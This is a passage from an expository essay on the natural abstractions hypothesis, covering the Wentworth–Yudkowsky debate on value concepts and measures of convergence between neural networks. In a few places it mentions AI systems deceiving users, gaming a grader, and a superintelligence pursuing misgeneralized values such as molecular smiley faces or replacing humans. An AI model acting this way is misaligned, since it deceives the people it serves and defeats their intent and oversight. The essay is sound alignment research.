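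Wentworth accepts that good performance does not rule this out. In the AXRP interview, he says an optimal system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and contain what looks like pure noise in between. The elephant-shaped representations were a milder case. He expects the extra structure to come from training, which should favor solutions that keep working when the data or the network's weights change a little. The theorems about simple networks partly support this, at least for changes to the weights. *The Plan* concedes that natural latents reveal a lot about which information a learner must pass on, but much less about how the learner represents it. Natural latents also don't supply the laws that relate high-level quantities, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas.

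### Who divides the world into parts?

The assumption that Alice and Bob divide their observations in the same way is stronger than it looks. Two friends, for example, might go to the theater and sit in different rows, but always on the same side of the central aisle as each other. Each tosses a coin to choose between the first and the third seat from the aisle. If seats on the right count as positive and seats on the left as negative, each friend's position is 1, 3, −1 or −3.

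The natural latent for the two positions is the side of the aisle. Either position reveals the side, and once we know the side, one friend's position gives no more information about the other's. But we can also describe the same evening by two other numbers, the midpoint between the positions and the first position minus the second. If the friends sit at 1 and 3, these numbers are 2 and −2.

We can never tell the side from the difference between the positions, so the side is no longer natural. The natural latent is now whether the friends are equally far from the aisle. They are when the difference is zero, which is also when the midpoint is 1, 3, −1 or −3, so we can work it out from either number. Once we know it, learning one number doesn't help us predict the other. The two descriptions contain the same information but have different natural latents.

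A defender can reply that the physical world favors some descriptions over others. Objects directly affect only what is near them, and eyes and cameras take in one patch of the world at a time, so a learner will naturally start from positions rather than from quantities that combine things in different places. This is a good reply for raw images, but it is less convincing for science, where physicists routinely describe two bodies by their center of mass and the distance between them. It is also little help with language models, whose inputs are words people have already chosen.

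### Purposes and finer concepts

At least two essays, including *Abstractions are not Natural*, reject the hypothesis on the grounds that concepts depend on whoever uses them. Even in the gear example, what counts as "far away" depends on which effects one wants to predict. The gear's angle matters to the rest of the gearbox but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy, and an engineer who studies wear on the gear's teeth needs details that the angle leaves out.

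The natural reply is that purposes only select from a stock of concepts that the world supplies. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but they would acquire one quickly if they saw some. This reply works best if there are clear gaps between the concepts in the stock. A learner could track a gear's speed, its temperature or, in principle, any mixture of the two. If all the mixtures were about equally useful, a network could learn a concept that differs slightly from ours but passes every familiar test. In CoinRun, for example, an agent could head for a point somewhere between the coin and the end of the level. Defenders expect such mixtures to be much less useful than speed or temperature alone. That seems right for gears, but no theorem establishes it for concepts in general.

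A learner's purposes influence its concepts more when its memory is limited. A learner with enough memory can keep all the information that is relevant to distant parts of the world, whatever its goals. One with less memory must leave some of it out, and what it can best do without depends on its goals. Human minds are surely limited in this way, so some of our concepts may reflect human needs as well as the world's structure, as Dreyfus said of chairs. An AI system that has to predict people's behavior would still have a reason to learn the concept of a chair, because people treat chairs alike. The system would not need a body itself, because people's bodies and habits are part of the world it models.

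A stronger mind may also draw distinctions that we don't. With a million flips instead of 1,000, an observer could typically measure a coin's bias to within 0.0005, and could tell apart coins that look identical to us. Or it might find that the bias drifts slightly as the coin wears, so that what we call the "bias" is only an average. The theorem is somewhat reassuring, because a finer latent that satisfies mediation still determines any natural latent of ours. But it doesn't guarantee that our latents determine the finer one. A system could understand everything we say about coins and still base its decisions on distinctions that we have no concepts to express or check.

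Mathematics can't settle how many human concepts are natural, and Wentworth has said from the start that the hypothesis needs empirical tests. In 2021 he hoped to build a program that would find the natural concepts in any environment, so that researchers could compare them with ours. Two years later, critics were still waiting for major experiments. *The Plan* calls natural latents a foothold and reports that Wentworth and Lorell have turned to looking for the next one, without yet knowing what it will be. They base their confidence mainly on other evidence, including that people can learn one another's words at all and that researchers have found similarities between separately trained networks.

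The evidence so far favors a moderate version of the hypothesis. A good explanation, which does not involve bodies, exists for why very different learners should arrive at the same concepts of things like temperature, a coin's bias and the position of a solid object. The explanation is weaker for concepts that depend more on the people who use them. A reader commenting on *The Plan* gives "love" and "humor" as examples of concepts that may be natural for humans but less so for an AI system with a different kind of mind.

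## Value concepts whose boundaries depend on the valuer

The natural abstractions hypothesis could hold for most concepts but fail for the ones people care about most if "love" and "humor" are less natural for an AI system than "temperature" is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early argument for this possibility in a dispute about smiling faces.

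In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines care about people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what the simple machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained this way would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence with these values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

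Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this a contradiction because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, which even simple networks could learn to do.

### Seeing a difference and caring about it

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), replied that any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, and that the hard part is knowing which differences matter. In his example, a machine learns from three smiles as positive examples and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. It is later shown new things: a smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two molecule-sized factories and two molecular smiley faces.

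There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to sort the new things into positive and negative, all consistent with the original labels. Hibbard wanted the one that accepts only the human smile, but another accepts the smiley faces too. A machine that sorts the second way may be able to distinguish smiley faces from human faces, but the difference doesn't affect what it values.

So far, this repeats the underdetermination claim, but Yudkowsky adds a reason why the answer people want is especially hard to learn. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. The same person would reject a molecular smiley face when deciding what a powerful machine should produce more of. What counts as a smile depends on the person's purpose, which comes from their values. Yudkowsky calls such a category unnatural. He argues that people rarely notice how much their values contribute,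 because they apply them without thinking about it and the result looks like a plain fact about smiles.

Some cases are harder still because the people who supply the labels have not yet decided which label is right. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether removing it was murder. No ancient doctor could keep a person in that condition alive, so the considerations that divided Americans would have played no part in labeling the pictures. Moving the coin in a few levels was enough in CoinRun, but nobody can add a decisive example here while people still disagree about how to label it.

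Yudkowsky also objected that, under Hibbard's plan, a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could still satisfy its values by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. Smiles are a bad proxy for the happiness Hibbard wanted, and a better concept of a smile would not fix that.

Hibbard has turned out to be partly right. Current language models can easily explain why someone who wants more smiles in the world would not be satisfied with molecular smiley faces. But Yudkowsky was asking what a machine would count as a smile under its own values, and a model can explain correctly what a person wants without valuing the same thing.

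### From electrons to values

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for one belief that would explain most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstractions hypothesis. As evidence, he quoted a 2022 list in which Yudkowsky called AI thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

If this were right, Wentworth argues, developers could not express "do what I mean" in the system's concepts, or the expression would be so long that training it in would require extreme precision. A system that cared about humans would care about whatever fitted its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted it and took fewer resources. Wentworth considers a 99 percent chance of catastrophe reasonable in such a world, and puts perhaps 10 to 20 percent on Yudkowsky being right about concepts. Together,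 these figures imply a risk of roughly 10 to 20 percent from this source alone, so the worry is substantial even for the hypothesis's main advocate.

Yudkowsky's answer, in a comment the next day, was milder than the list. He expects agreement between human and AI concepts to fall off gradually:

- Concepts that only serve to predict the natural world should match fairly well. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system.
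- Concepts tied to possible actions should match less well.
- Reflective concepts, which involve facts about the system's own internals, should match least.

He places human values in the last group, along with corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let people correct it. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a feature of the environment, and an AI system may have nothing like effort. It might instead track how well each of seven kinds of method works on a problem, without any overall notion of "easy". He allows that the concept may be general enough for the system to have some match for it. He also guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether training can reliably aim a system at a concept it has, which is a separate problem.

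### Easy for whom?

"Easy to understand" is an observer-dependent concept, meaning its boundary depends on the makeup of whoever uses it. Let effort(x, s) be the effort a mind with makeup s needs to understand x. Something is easy to understand if this effort is below some limit. The everyday phrase leaves out s, and people implicitly fill in their own makeup.

Suppose a theorem has two proofs, a one-page proof that depends on a picture and another that consists of 40,000 routine steps. A mathematician needs an hour for the first and, at a minute per step, about 667 hours for the second. A simple proof-checking program can check the second in moments, but it can't use the picture until someone spells it out. If the mathematician and the program each took "easy to understand" to mean "easy for me to understand", they would choose opposite proofs. They might never disagree about short proofs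 without pictures, so nobody would notice that their concepts were different.

But a mind can also fill in the blank with someone other than itself. The value of cost(x, human) is a fact about the world, and a mind that never struggles with long proofs could still learn that people do. Wentworth relied on this distinction when he replied to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI system would not use "easy to understand" internally the way a human does, but argued that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, even if the system uses it for different purposes.

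### The argument and six test cases

Yudkowsky's comment is brief, but its argument about values needs roughly these steps:

1. Capable learners come to share concepts whose boundaries depend only on the world.
2. The boundaries of some concepts depend on the makeup of whoever uses them.
3. Many of the concepts that make up human values are of this kind.
4. AI systems differ from people in makeup.
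5. So an AI system's own value concepts will probably differ from ours, even if its concepts of physical things match.

The first step concedes most of Wentworth's position, and the fourth is hard to deny. The third step is the doubtful one, and six examples help to test it.

| Concept | What decides whether something falls under it | A case that divides judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon | The part it plays in holding quarks together | None known |
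| Apple | The kind of tree it grew on | A crab apple, for a botanist and a cook |
| Marriage | Laws, religious rules and customs | A couple with a civil divorce and a Catholic annulment |
| Easy to understand | The effort of whoever has to understand it | The proof with 40,000 steps |
| Pain | What is happening in the one who suffers | A lobster in boiling water |
| Fairness | How the judge weighs work, need and equality | Pay for unequal hours |

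In the discussion below Wentworth's post, gluons, apples and marriage appear as examples of concepts that are not reflective. This is clearly right for gluons, and nearly right for apples, since cooks and botanists disagree only about borderline cases. Marriage is less clear, because a priest may say that a couple whose marriage was annulled were never married, while a lawyer says they were. Still, a visitor from another planet could learn both rules and predict both answers. Marriage depends on people, but not on the makeup of whoever is classifying the couple, so it does not support the argument.

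Pain is an intermediate case. Whether a person is in pain is a fact about that person, and a system that has never felt pain can learn what causes it and how people react to it. But when people judge whether a lobster feels pain, they go partly by how much it resembles them. A system that feels no pain could not use itself as the point of comparison, and would have to rely on something else, such as the lobster's nerves or behavior.

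Fairness is the example that best supports Yudkowsky's view. Suppose two people earn $100 together, one by working eight hours and the other by working two. Dividing the money by hours gives them $80 and $20, and dividing it equally gives them $50 each. If the second person has three children to feed, some judges will want to give that person more than half. Even if a system could predict what every judge would say, it would still need its own way of weighing these considerations, or a rule for choosing among the judges, to decide what is fair.

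The third premise is therefore partly true. Many things people value, such as freedom from pain, are facts about people that an outsider can learn. But how much each one counts, and how far the concepts extend to unfamiliar beings, depend much more on who is judging.

### What Yudkowsky shares with Dreyfus

Dreyfus would have recognized the second of Yudkowsky's three groups. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used "affordance" to mean what a thing lets a creature do. For example, a floor affords walking, and the chair Dreyfus discussed affords sitting. Dreyfus also mentions mountains, which are tall and impassable for creatures with our size and legs, and mailboxes, which afford mailing letters only to people who have grown up with mail.

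According to both arguments, some boundaries that seem to lie in the world depend on the creature that draws them, so we should expect a learner with a different makeup to draw them elsewhere. The arguments differ in how widely this applies, which parts of the makeup matter, and what happens when the boundaries differ.

| | Dreyfus | Yudkowsky in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts differ | Potentially all, since bodies influence even perception | Mainly those tied to action and to the system's own internals |
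| What causes the difference | Brain structure, body, needs and upbringing | How the mind works inside, for example whether it has anything like effort |
| What would remove it | A robot with a body and upbringing like ours | Not a body alone |
| What follows | The system cannot learn our skills | A skilled system may value the wrong things |

The mailbox example shows why the narrower argument is stronger. A language model has no letters to send, but it can learn what mailboxes are for from people's habits, as it can with chairs. Dreyfus could correctly reply that the mailbox does not draw the model to do anything, but the model does not need that to predict or advise. Yudkowsky's argument is about the concepts a system uses in its own evaluations. The example does not undermine it, because a mind can know everything about what attracts us and still be attracted by something else.

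A humanlike robot could share our concepts of physical objects without sharing our value concepts. Suppose engineers built one with our size, our joints and a humanlike childhood, but gave it a mind that never tires of thinking and can copy itself. It would meet most of Dreyfus's conditions for seeing chairs and mountains as we do, but its notions of "easy", "risky" or "a waste of time" might be far from ours. Many human judgments about how to live involve these notions.

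### Alien content

Philosophers of language also ask whether an AI system's internal states could mean something that no human word means. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways an AI system might be alien to us. Its content is alien if its terms or states stand for things that ours do not, and its metasemantics is alien if different kinds of facts determine what they stand for than for ours. For instance, only the metasemantics would be alien if "apple" meant apple for a person because they grew up around apples, and for a language model because of how the word is distributed in text.

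Cappelen and Dever argue that the metasemantics of AI will be alien to some extent. The case for alien content is more tentative. *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics*, a talk abstract, describes much of the work as exploratory and aims largely to persuade people that alien contents are possible. The philosopher Matti Eklund, whose main interest is alien content, adds that we can ask how an AI's meanings would relate to ours before deciding whether it really understands language. The fragile patterns behind adversarial examples may be an example of alien content.

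Some of this work is more hopeful. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) use externalism, the view that what we mean depends partly on things outside our heads, to explain how humans and AI systems could understand each other. In Tyler Burge's well-known 1979 example of externalism, a patient tells a doctor about arthritis in the thigh, not knowing that arthritis affects only joints. Burge holds that the patient still means arthritis, and so has a false belief about it, because the word belongs to a community that uses it correctly.

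By the same reasoning, a machine that learned "smile" from us and applies it to molecular smiley faces would be wrong about smiles. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had suggested that such a machine could just as well be right about a type of its own. Externalism gives people a reason to call the machine's answer an error, and perhaps a way to discuss it with the machine, but it does much less to protect them from what the machine does. The patient will accept the doctor's correction, but a machine that means "smile" and sorts smiles wrongly will produce the same smiley faces as one that means something else.

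### Predicting people without sharing their concepts

People's values and behavior both depend on what goes on inside them. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, defenders of shared concepts conclude from this that any system that predicts people efficiently will represent their values. It should even represent what people are trying and failing to say about their values, much as a teacher who knows the right answer can better predict students' mistakes.

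Wentworth mostly agrees, but he argued the opposing case as a devil's advocate. He imagined an AI system that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields. It would pass an exam by calculating which output causes the grader to award points, without having to understand the questions. Its simulation would contain people, but its reasoning would use no human concepts, so any instruction would have to be described in terms of quantum fields.

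Such a system is possible in principle but would need far too much computation, and nobody is building anything like it. Real systems have limited computing power and learn from human language, and both of these strongly favor compact notions such as "she wants to be left alone". Capable systems will therefore almost certainly represent what people value in some form. Anyone who denies this has to explain how such systems could persuade, comfort or deceive people so well without doing so.

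The harder problem is that a good predictor needs several notions of what a person values. For example, a man might smoke every day and say that nothing matters more to him than his health, but after long thought he might decide that he prefers the cigarettes. To predict him, a system has to represent what he does, what he says he values, and what he might come to endorse. "What he values" could refer to any of the three. And for questions he has never considered, there may be no definite answer about what he would endorse, because it could depend on which arguments he hears first.

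In a comparison from the same discussion, a thermostat set to 20 degrees might "want" its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20 degrees. Its behavior in an ordinary house fits all three descriptions. To a superintelligence, human behavior might likewise fit several sets of values. The comparison exaggerates, since people, unlike thermostats, can answer questions about what they want, but it shows that the underdetermination claim applies to us as well. Even a system that predicts us perfectly must choose how to extend our values to cases we have never faced.

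Wentworth suggests avoiding part of the difficulty by first giving a powerful AI system jobs in science and engineering, which would not require many reflective concepts. This would help, although a system that designs a power plant still has to know which side effects people would refuse to accept.

### Learning from human books

A mind whose concepts were wholly foreign would also be at a disadvantage, because it could not understand our physics textbooks. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, and experiments take time however fast the mind thinks. Jilk (2017) defends a related claim in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*. He argues that a system can sustain an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly make themselves more intelligent, only if it has a faculty for concepts and language that functions much like ours.

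This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 view that AI would be completely alien. It is weaker against his 2024 view that agreement falls off gradually, since he expects agreement about electrons. But physics textbooks also contain judgments that a derivation is simple or elegant, or that an approximation is good enough, so a reader who learns physics from them also learns something about what humans find easy and useful. The same libraries hold novels, court judgments and advice columns. A system that can use the physics will probably understand much of the rest, though it need not adopt any of it.

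### People differ too

If different internals lead to different values, two people should also have this problem. "Be helpful" means something slightly different to each of them, and each might misunderstand the other in an unusual situation. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that human brains share almost the same architecture, so people differ much less from each other than from a machine. The problem is then a matter of degree, and someone has to say how much difference is too much.

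Values can survive the loss of some concepts. People blind from birth, for example, lack visual concepts and are no less kind for it. But they share hunger, fear, friendship and nearly everything else with the sighted, so the example doesn't show that values would survive larger differences. Measurements of how much people disagree with one another are a better standard for judging machines. How much a difference matters also depends on power. Most people can live with a neighbor whose idea of fairness differs from theirs because the neighbor cannot impose it on everyone.

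Davidad, an AI safety researcher, takes a much more optimistic view in the dialogue *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026). He thinks leading language models, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, grasped a natural concept of goodness that goes beyond imitating human values. In his view, this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn basically all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent versions.

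His opponent in the dialogue replies that neither humans nor language models have found such a concept, because human morals work close to ordinary experience but fail badly outside it, and the models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt. Davidad also says that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, and his opponent objects that for many people it has some.

The evidence for Davidad's view is thin. He says that long conversations with the models restored his confidence in it, and that question-and-answer tests do not capture the concept at all. He concedes that models still often try to deceive their users, which he attributes to their applying the concept unreliably.

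His idea of correction also makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved a concept or misgeneralized it. Suppose a system finds our notion of fairness inconsistent and replaces it with a more coherent one. It may have noticed something we missed, or it may have generalized from our examples in its own way. In both cases it would agree with us about familiar divisions of money and surprise us about unfamiliar ones. To tell which had happened, we would have to judge the surprising cases ourselves, using the notion of fairness the system had replaced.

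## Convergence between separately trained networks

Wentworth bases part of his confidence in shared concepts on reports that separately trained networks resemble one another internally. These reports also bear on Dreyfus's claim that networks may differ completely. But comparing two networks is difficult because their units do not correspond. The seventh unit of one network may have the same function as the ninetieth unit of another, or as twenty units together, and one network may have twice as many units as the other.

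### Three measures of similarity

The usual solution is to compare the relations among inputs instead of comparing units. Researchers give both networks the same items and measure how close together each network represents every pair. Two networks with entirely different units can still both represent a canary as closer to a robin than to a shark.

Suppose two networks each have only one middle unit, so each represents an animal as a single number. One arranges animals roughly by kind and the other roughly by size.

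| | Canary | Robin | Ostrich | Salmon | Shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind network | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Size network | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 12 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances. Five animals form ten pairs, and each network gives every pair a distance. The canary and the ostrich, for example, are 3 apart in the kind network and 8 apart in the size network. RSA is the correlation between the two lists of ten distances, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is about 0.32. (Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead.)

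Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses products instead of distances. One first subtracts each unit's average over all the items, so with an average of 5.6 the canary becomes −4.6 and the shark 6.4. For every pair of items i and j, one then multiplies the two representations unit by unit and adds up the results. This gives a table K for one network and L for the other:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

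The CKA score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a network's representations or enlarging them all equally doesn't change it. The two animal networks score 0.52. Large products count most, so CKA depends heavily on broad contrasts, such as the one between small birds and sharks.

The measure called mutual nearest neighbors ignores exact distances. For each item, one lists the k closest items in each network, counts how many are on both lists and divides by k. With k = 2 the animals give:

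| Animal | Nearest two in the kind network | Nearest two in the size network | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | robin, ostrich | robin, salmon | 1/2 |
| Robin | canary, ostrich | canary, salmon | 1/2 |
| Ostrich | robin, canary | shark, salmon | 0 |
| Salmon | shark, ostrich | robin, canary | 0 |
| Shark | salmon, ostrich | ostrich, salmon | 1 |

The average is 0.4. The same pair of networks therefore scores 0.32, 0.52 or 0.40, depending on the measure.

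### Colors for four species

A version of RSA appeared in 1998 as part of a philosophical dispute. In 1989, Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept is a position in a network's space of activity patterns, and that concepts with similar meanings have positions close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two people would then share a concept only if it had the same position in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning, but sameness of meaning was what Churchland had set out to explain.

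Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match as long as the points are at the same relative distances from one another. One can compare these distances even between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. They tested the idea on networks that learned to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the light measurements in one of four formats, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the senses of different species. For each format, they trained five networks from different random weights.

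Networks with the same input format had very similar distances after training, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different formats were also above 0.8 for three of the four formats. Two of those three formats were almost equivalent to begin with, which explains part of the similarity. But the third correlated with them at only about 0.6 before training, so learning the task did bring the networks closer together. However, all of the networks had learned the same five color words, which makes any network more likely to group the samples by color.

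Laakso and Cottrell expanded this work into a longer article in 2000. They had shown that one can compare two networks without first matching their dimensions, and Churchland used their results to defend his theory. The results do not settle whether networks with matching distances also have matching meanings.

### Translating between networks

In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues proposed ways of matching individual units across separately trained networks. Another method from that year, model stitching, tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers cut two networks in the middle and join the front of one to the back of the other with a small trained adapter. If the combined network works well, the front half supplies the features the back half needs, in a form the adapter can translate. The adapter has to be simple because a powerful one could compute many of those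 features itself.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that join parts of separately trained networks. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used an adapter to join part of a network trained on photographs of objects to part of one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, were easier to exchange than later ones. Other researchers needed no adapter when they described each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts. They could then combine the front of a network trained on English with the back of one trained on French. In another experiment, a simple linear map was enough to pass representations from an image network to a language model, which could then describe the pictures.

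Some methods learn a translation without matched pairs of pictures and texts. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) caution that such results come from restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 categories, and do not extend to realistic data.

### Shadows of the same world

Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, purposes and kinds of input differ. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are shadows of the same world, and networks that learn from either may recover the things that cast them. The hypothesis resembles Wentworth's claim that different learners find the same concepts, but it concerns whole patterns of similarity.

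To test the idea, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks. The networks that could do more of a set of 19 visual tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weaker networks varied more.

Huh and colleagues' main experiment compared image networks with language models trained only on text. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to the image networks and the pictures' captions to the language models. For each item, they measured how many of its ten nearest neighbors in one network were also among its ten nearest in the other. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image networks. But the scores reached only 0.16, so an item's two lists had on average between one and two neighbors in common. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences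 left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation, if there is one. And networks favor simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. The first cause reduces underdetermination by adding examples, and the third removes some of what remains, as long as what counts as simple is similar across networks.

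Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Certain networks learn to represent two events a and b as similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance:

similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose thunder and lightning each occur in 1 percent of moments, and they occur together in 0.5 percent. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in only 0.01 percent, so they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. If every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one phrase, a collection of pictures and a collection of texts will contain the same ratio, and networks trained on either will learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found some support for this when they obtained roughly the same arrangement of colors from images as from text.

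Real pictures and phrases do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They also note that robotics has not shown the same convergence, and that systems built for one narrow task may rely on shortcuts. Networks may also converge for social reasons, since AI researchers often try to build systems that think like people and run them on similar hardware.

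The choice of measure also weakens the evidence. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only "a very weak trend". They had a reason to switch to comparing nearest neighbors, since CKA also depends on how far apart two networks place unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that distance hardly matters. Still, a result is less convincing if researchers choose the measure after seeing the scores. The Dreyfus brothers made a similar complaint about researchers who trained many networks and published the best one.

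### How much agreement is chance?

A similarity score means little unless we know what unrelated networks would score. Shuffling the animals' labels in one of the two imaginary networks provides this baseline by destroying any real relation between the networks. The table compares the actual scores with the averages over all possible shuffles.

| Measure | Actual score | Average after shuffling |
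|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.32 | 0 |
| CKA | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors, k = 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The neighbor score of 0.40 is worse than chance, because with five animals even two randomly chosen lists of two neighbors are likely to overlap.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that chance scores also depend on the size of the networks. For n items and representations with d units, the chance score of CKA is on the order of d/n. Each additional unit brings more accidental correlations with the other network's units, and CKA squares these, so they add up instead of canceling out. With 1,024 items, two sets of random numbers score about 0.09 if they have 100 units each, and about 0.5 if they have 1,024 each. The chance score for mutual nearest neighbors doesn't depend on the number of units. It is k/(n − 1), which is less than 0.01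 for the Wikipedia experiment.

The number of layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks to compare, so they try every combination and report the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 combinations. Deeper networks have more combinations, which tends to raise the highest score by chance, just as the highest of ten die rolls averages about 5.8 while a single roll averages 3.5. More capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise without any real convergence.

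To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times and repeat the whole search over layers for each shuffle. They then take a score τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed and treat it as zero:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, and any score below τ becomes zero. Across 204 pairs of image and language models tested on the Wikipedia pictures, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation dropped similarly for other measures of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbors.

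Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but find little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. Even among near neighbors, the networks did not agree on the exact distances. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. The trend that Huh and colleagues found by comparing neighbors remains after the correction, which partly vindicates their choice of that measure.

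### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbors is a local measure that considers only which items are nearest to each other, while CKA is a global measure that also depends on numerical similarities. Their results could therefore differ because of the scale or because of the use of numerical similarities.

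To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks shared. The tree for the kind network is the chain canary–robin–ostrich–salmon–shark, and the tree for the size network is canary–robin–salmon–ostrich–shark. They share two of their four links, canary–robin and ostrich–salmon, so the score is 0.5. Shuffling the labels would give 0.4 on average.

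With the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than chance, and more capable models generally shared more. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbor less weight if the two networks disagreed about its length. After putting the networks' distances a and b on a common scale, they used the weight

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter (this τ has nothing to do with the correction for chance). If one distance is 10 percent longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 but only 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and for τ = 0.01 it is practically zero. At these three settings, the neighbor scores kept on average 86, 39 and 6 percent of their original value, and the tree scores 83, 35 and 6 percent. Some decline was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. More tellingly, the advantage of more capable models also shrank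 as the test became stricter.

Gröger et al. and You et al. both found that networks agree on which items belong together but disagree on exact distances. They differ on why CKA lost its trend. You et al. are right that the cause could be its use of exact numbers rather than its global scale.

But the spanning tree also reflects local structure. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these make up at least half of its links. In the kind network, three of the four links are of this type, and only the link from ostrich to salmon connects the birds with the fish. This may partly explain why the tree scores and the neighbor scores had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. Counting only the links between clusters would be a better test of global agreement.

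Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks agree more on which things are neighbors than on the distances between them because they find the same attributes but weight them differently. On this account, a network represents each thing as a combination of attributes. Suppose a canary and a robin share the attributes "bird", "small" and "sings", while a canary and an ostrich share only "bird". If each attribute has a weight of 1, the canary's similarity is 3 to the robin and 1 to the ostrich. If "bird" has a weight of 5 instead, the similarities are 7 and 5. The robin is the closer neighbor with any positive weights, but the ratio between the two similarities depends on the network.

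### Fifteen million pictures

Even agreement on neighbors may be less detailed than it seems. In both imaginary networks, the shark's nearest neighbors are the salmon and the ostrich, but only because none of the other animals in the set of five is closer. Adding a tuna and a hippopotamus would end this perfect overlap, because the shark's nearest neighbors would then include the tuna in the kind network and might include the hippopotamus in the size network.

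Koepke and colleagues tested for this effect by searching for neighbors in a larger collection. Among 1,024 items, an image network and a language model scored 0.135 for the ten nearest neighbors and 0.058 for the single nearest. Among 15 million, these scores fell to 0.008 and 0.001. They are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbors among 15 million, but they are close to zero in absolute terms.

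Some scores fell less than this as the collection grew. Two language models of different sizes from the same family gave the same nearest neighbor about 60 percent of the time, whether the collection had a thousand items or a million. Pairs of image networks agreed less often, but their scores fell much less than those between images and text. The agreement between images and text also remained stable when it was measured over the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items.

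Networks trained on images and networks trained on text agree on broad categories but not on details. An image network may match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model may match the picture's caption to one about the same model of car in any pose. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbors are the nearest 1 percent, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is rather coarse.

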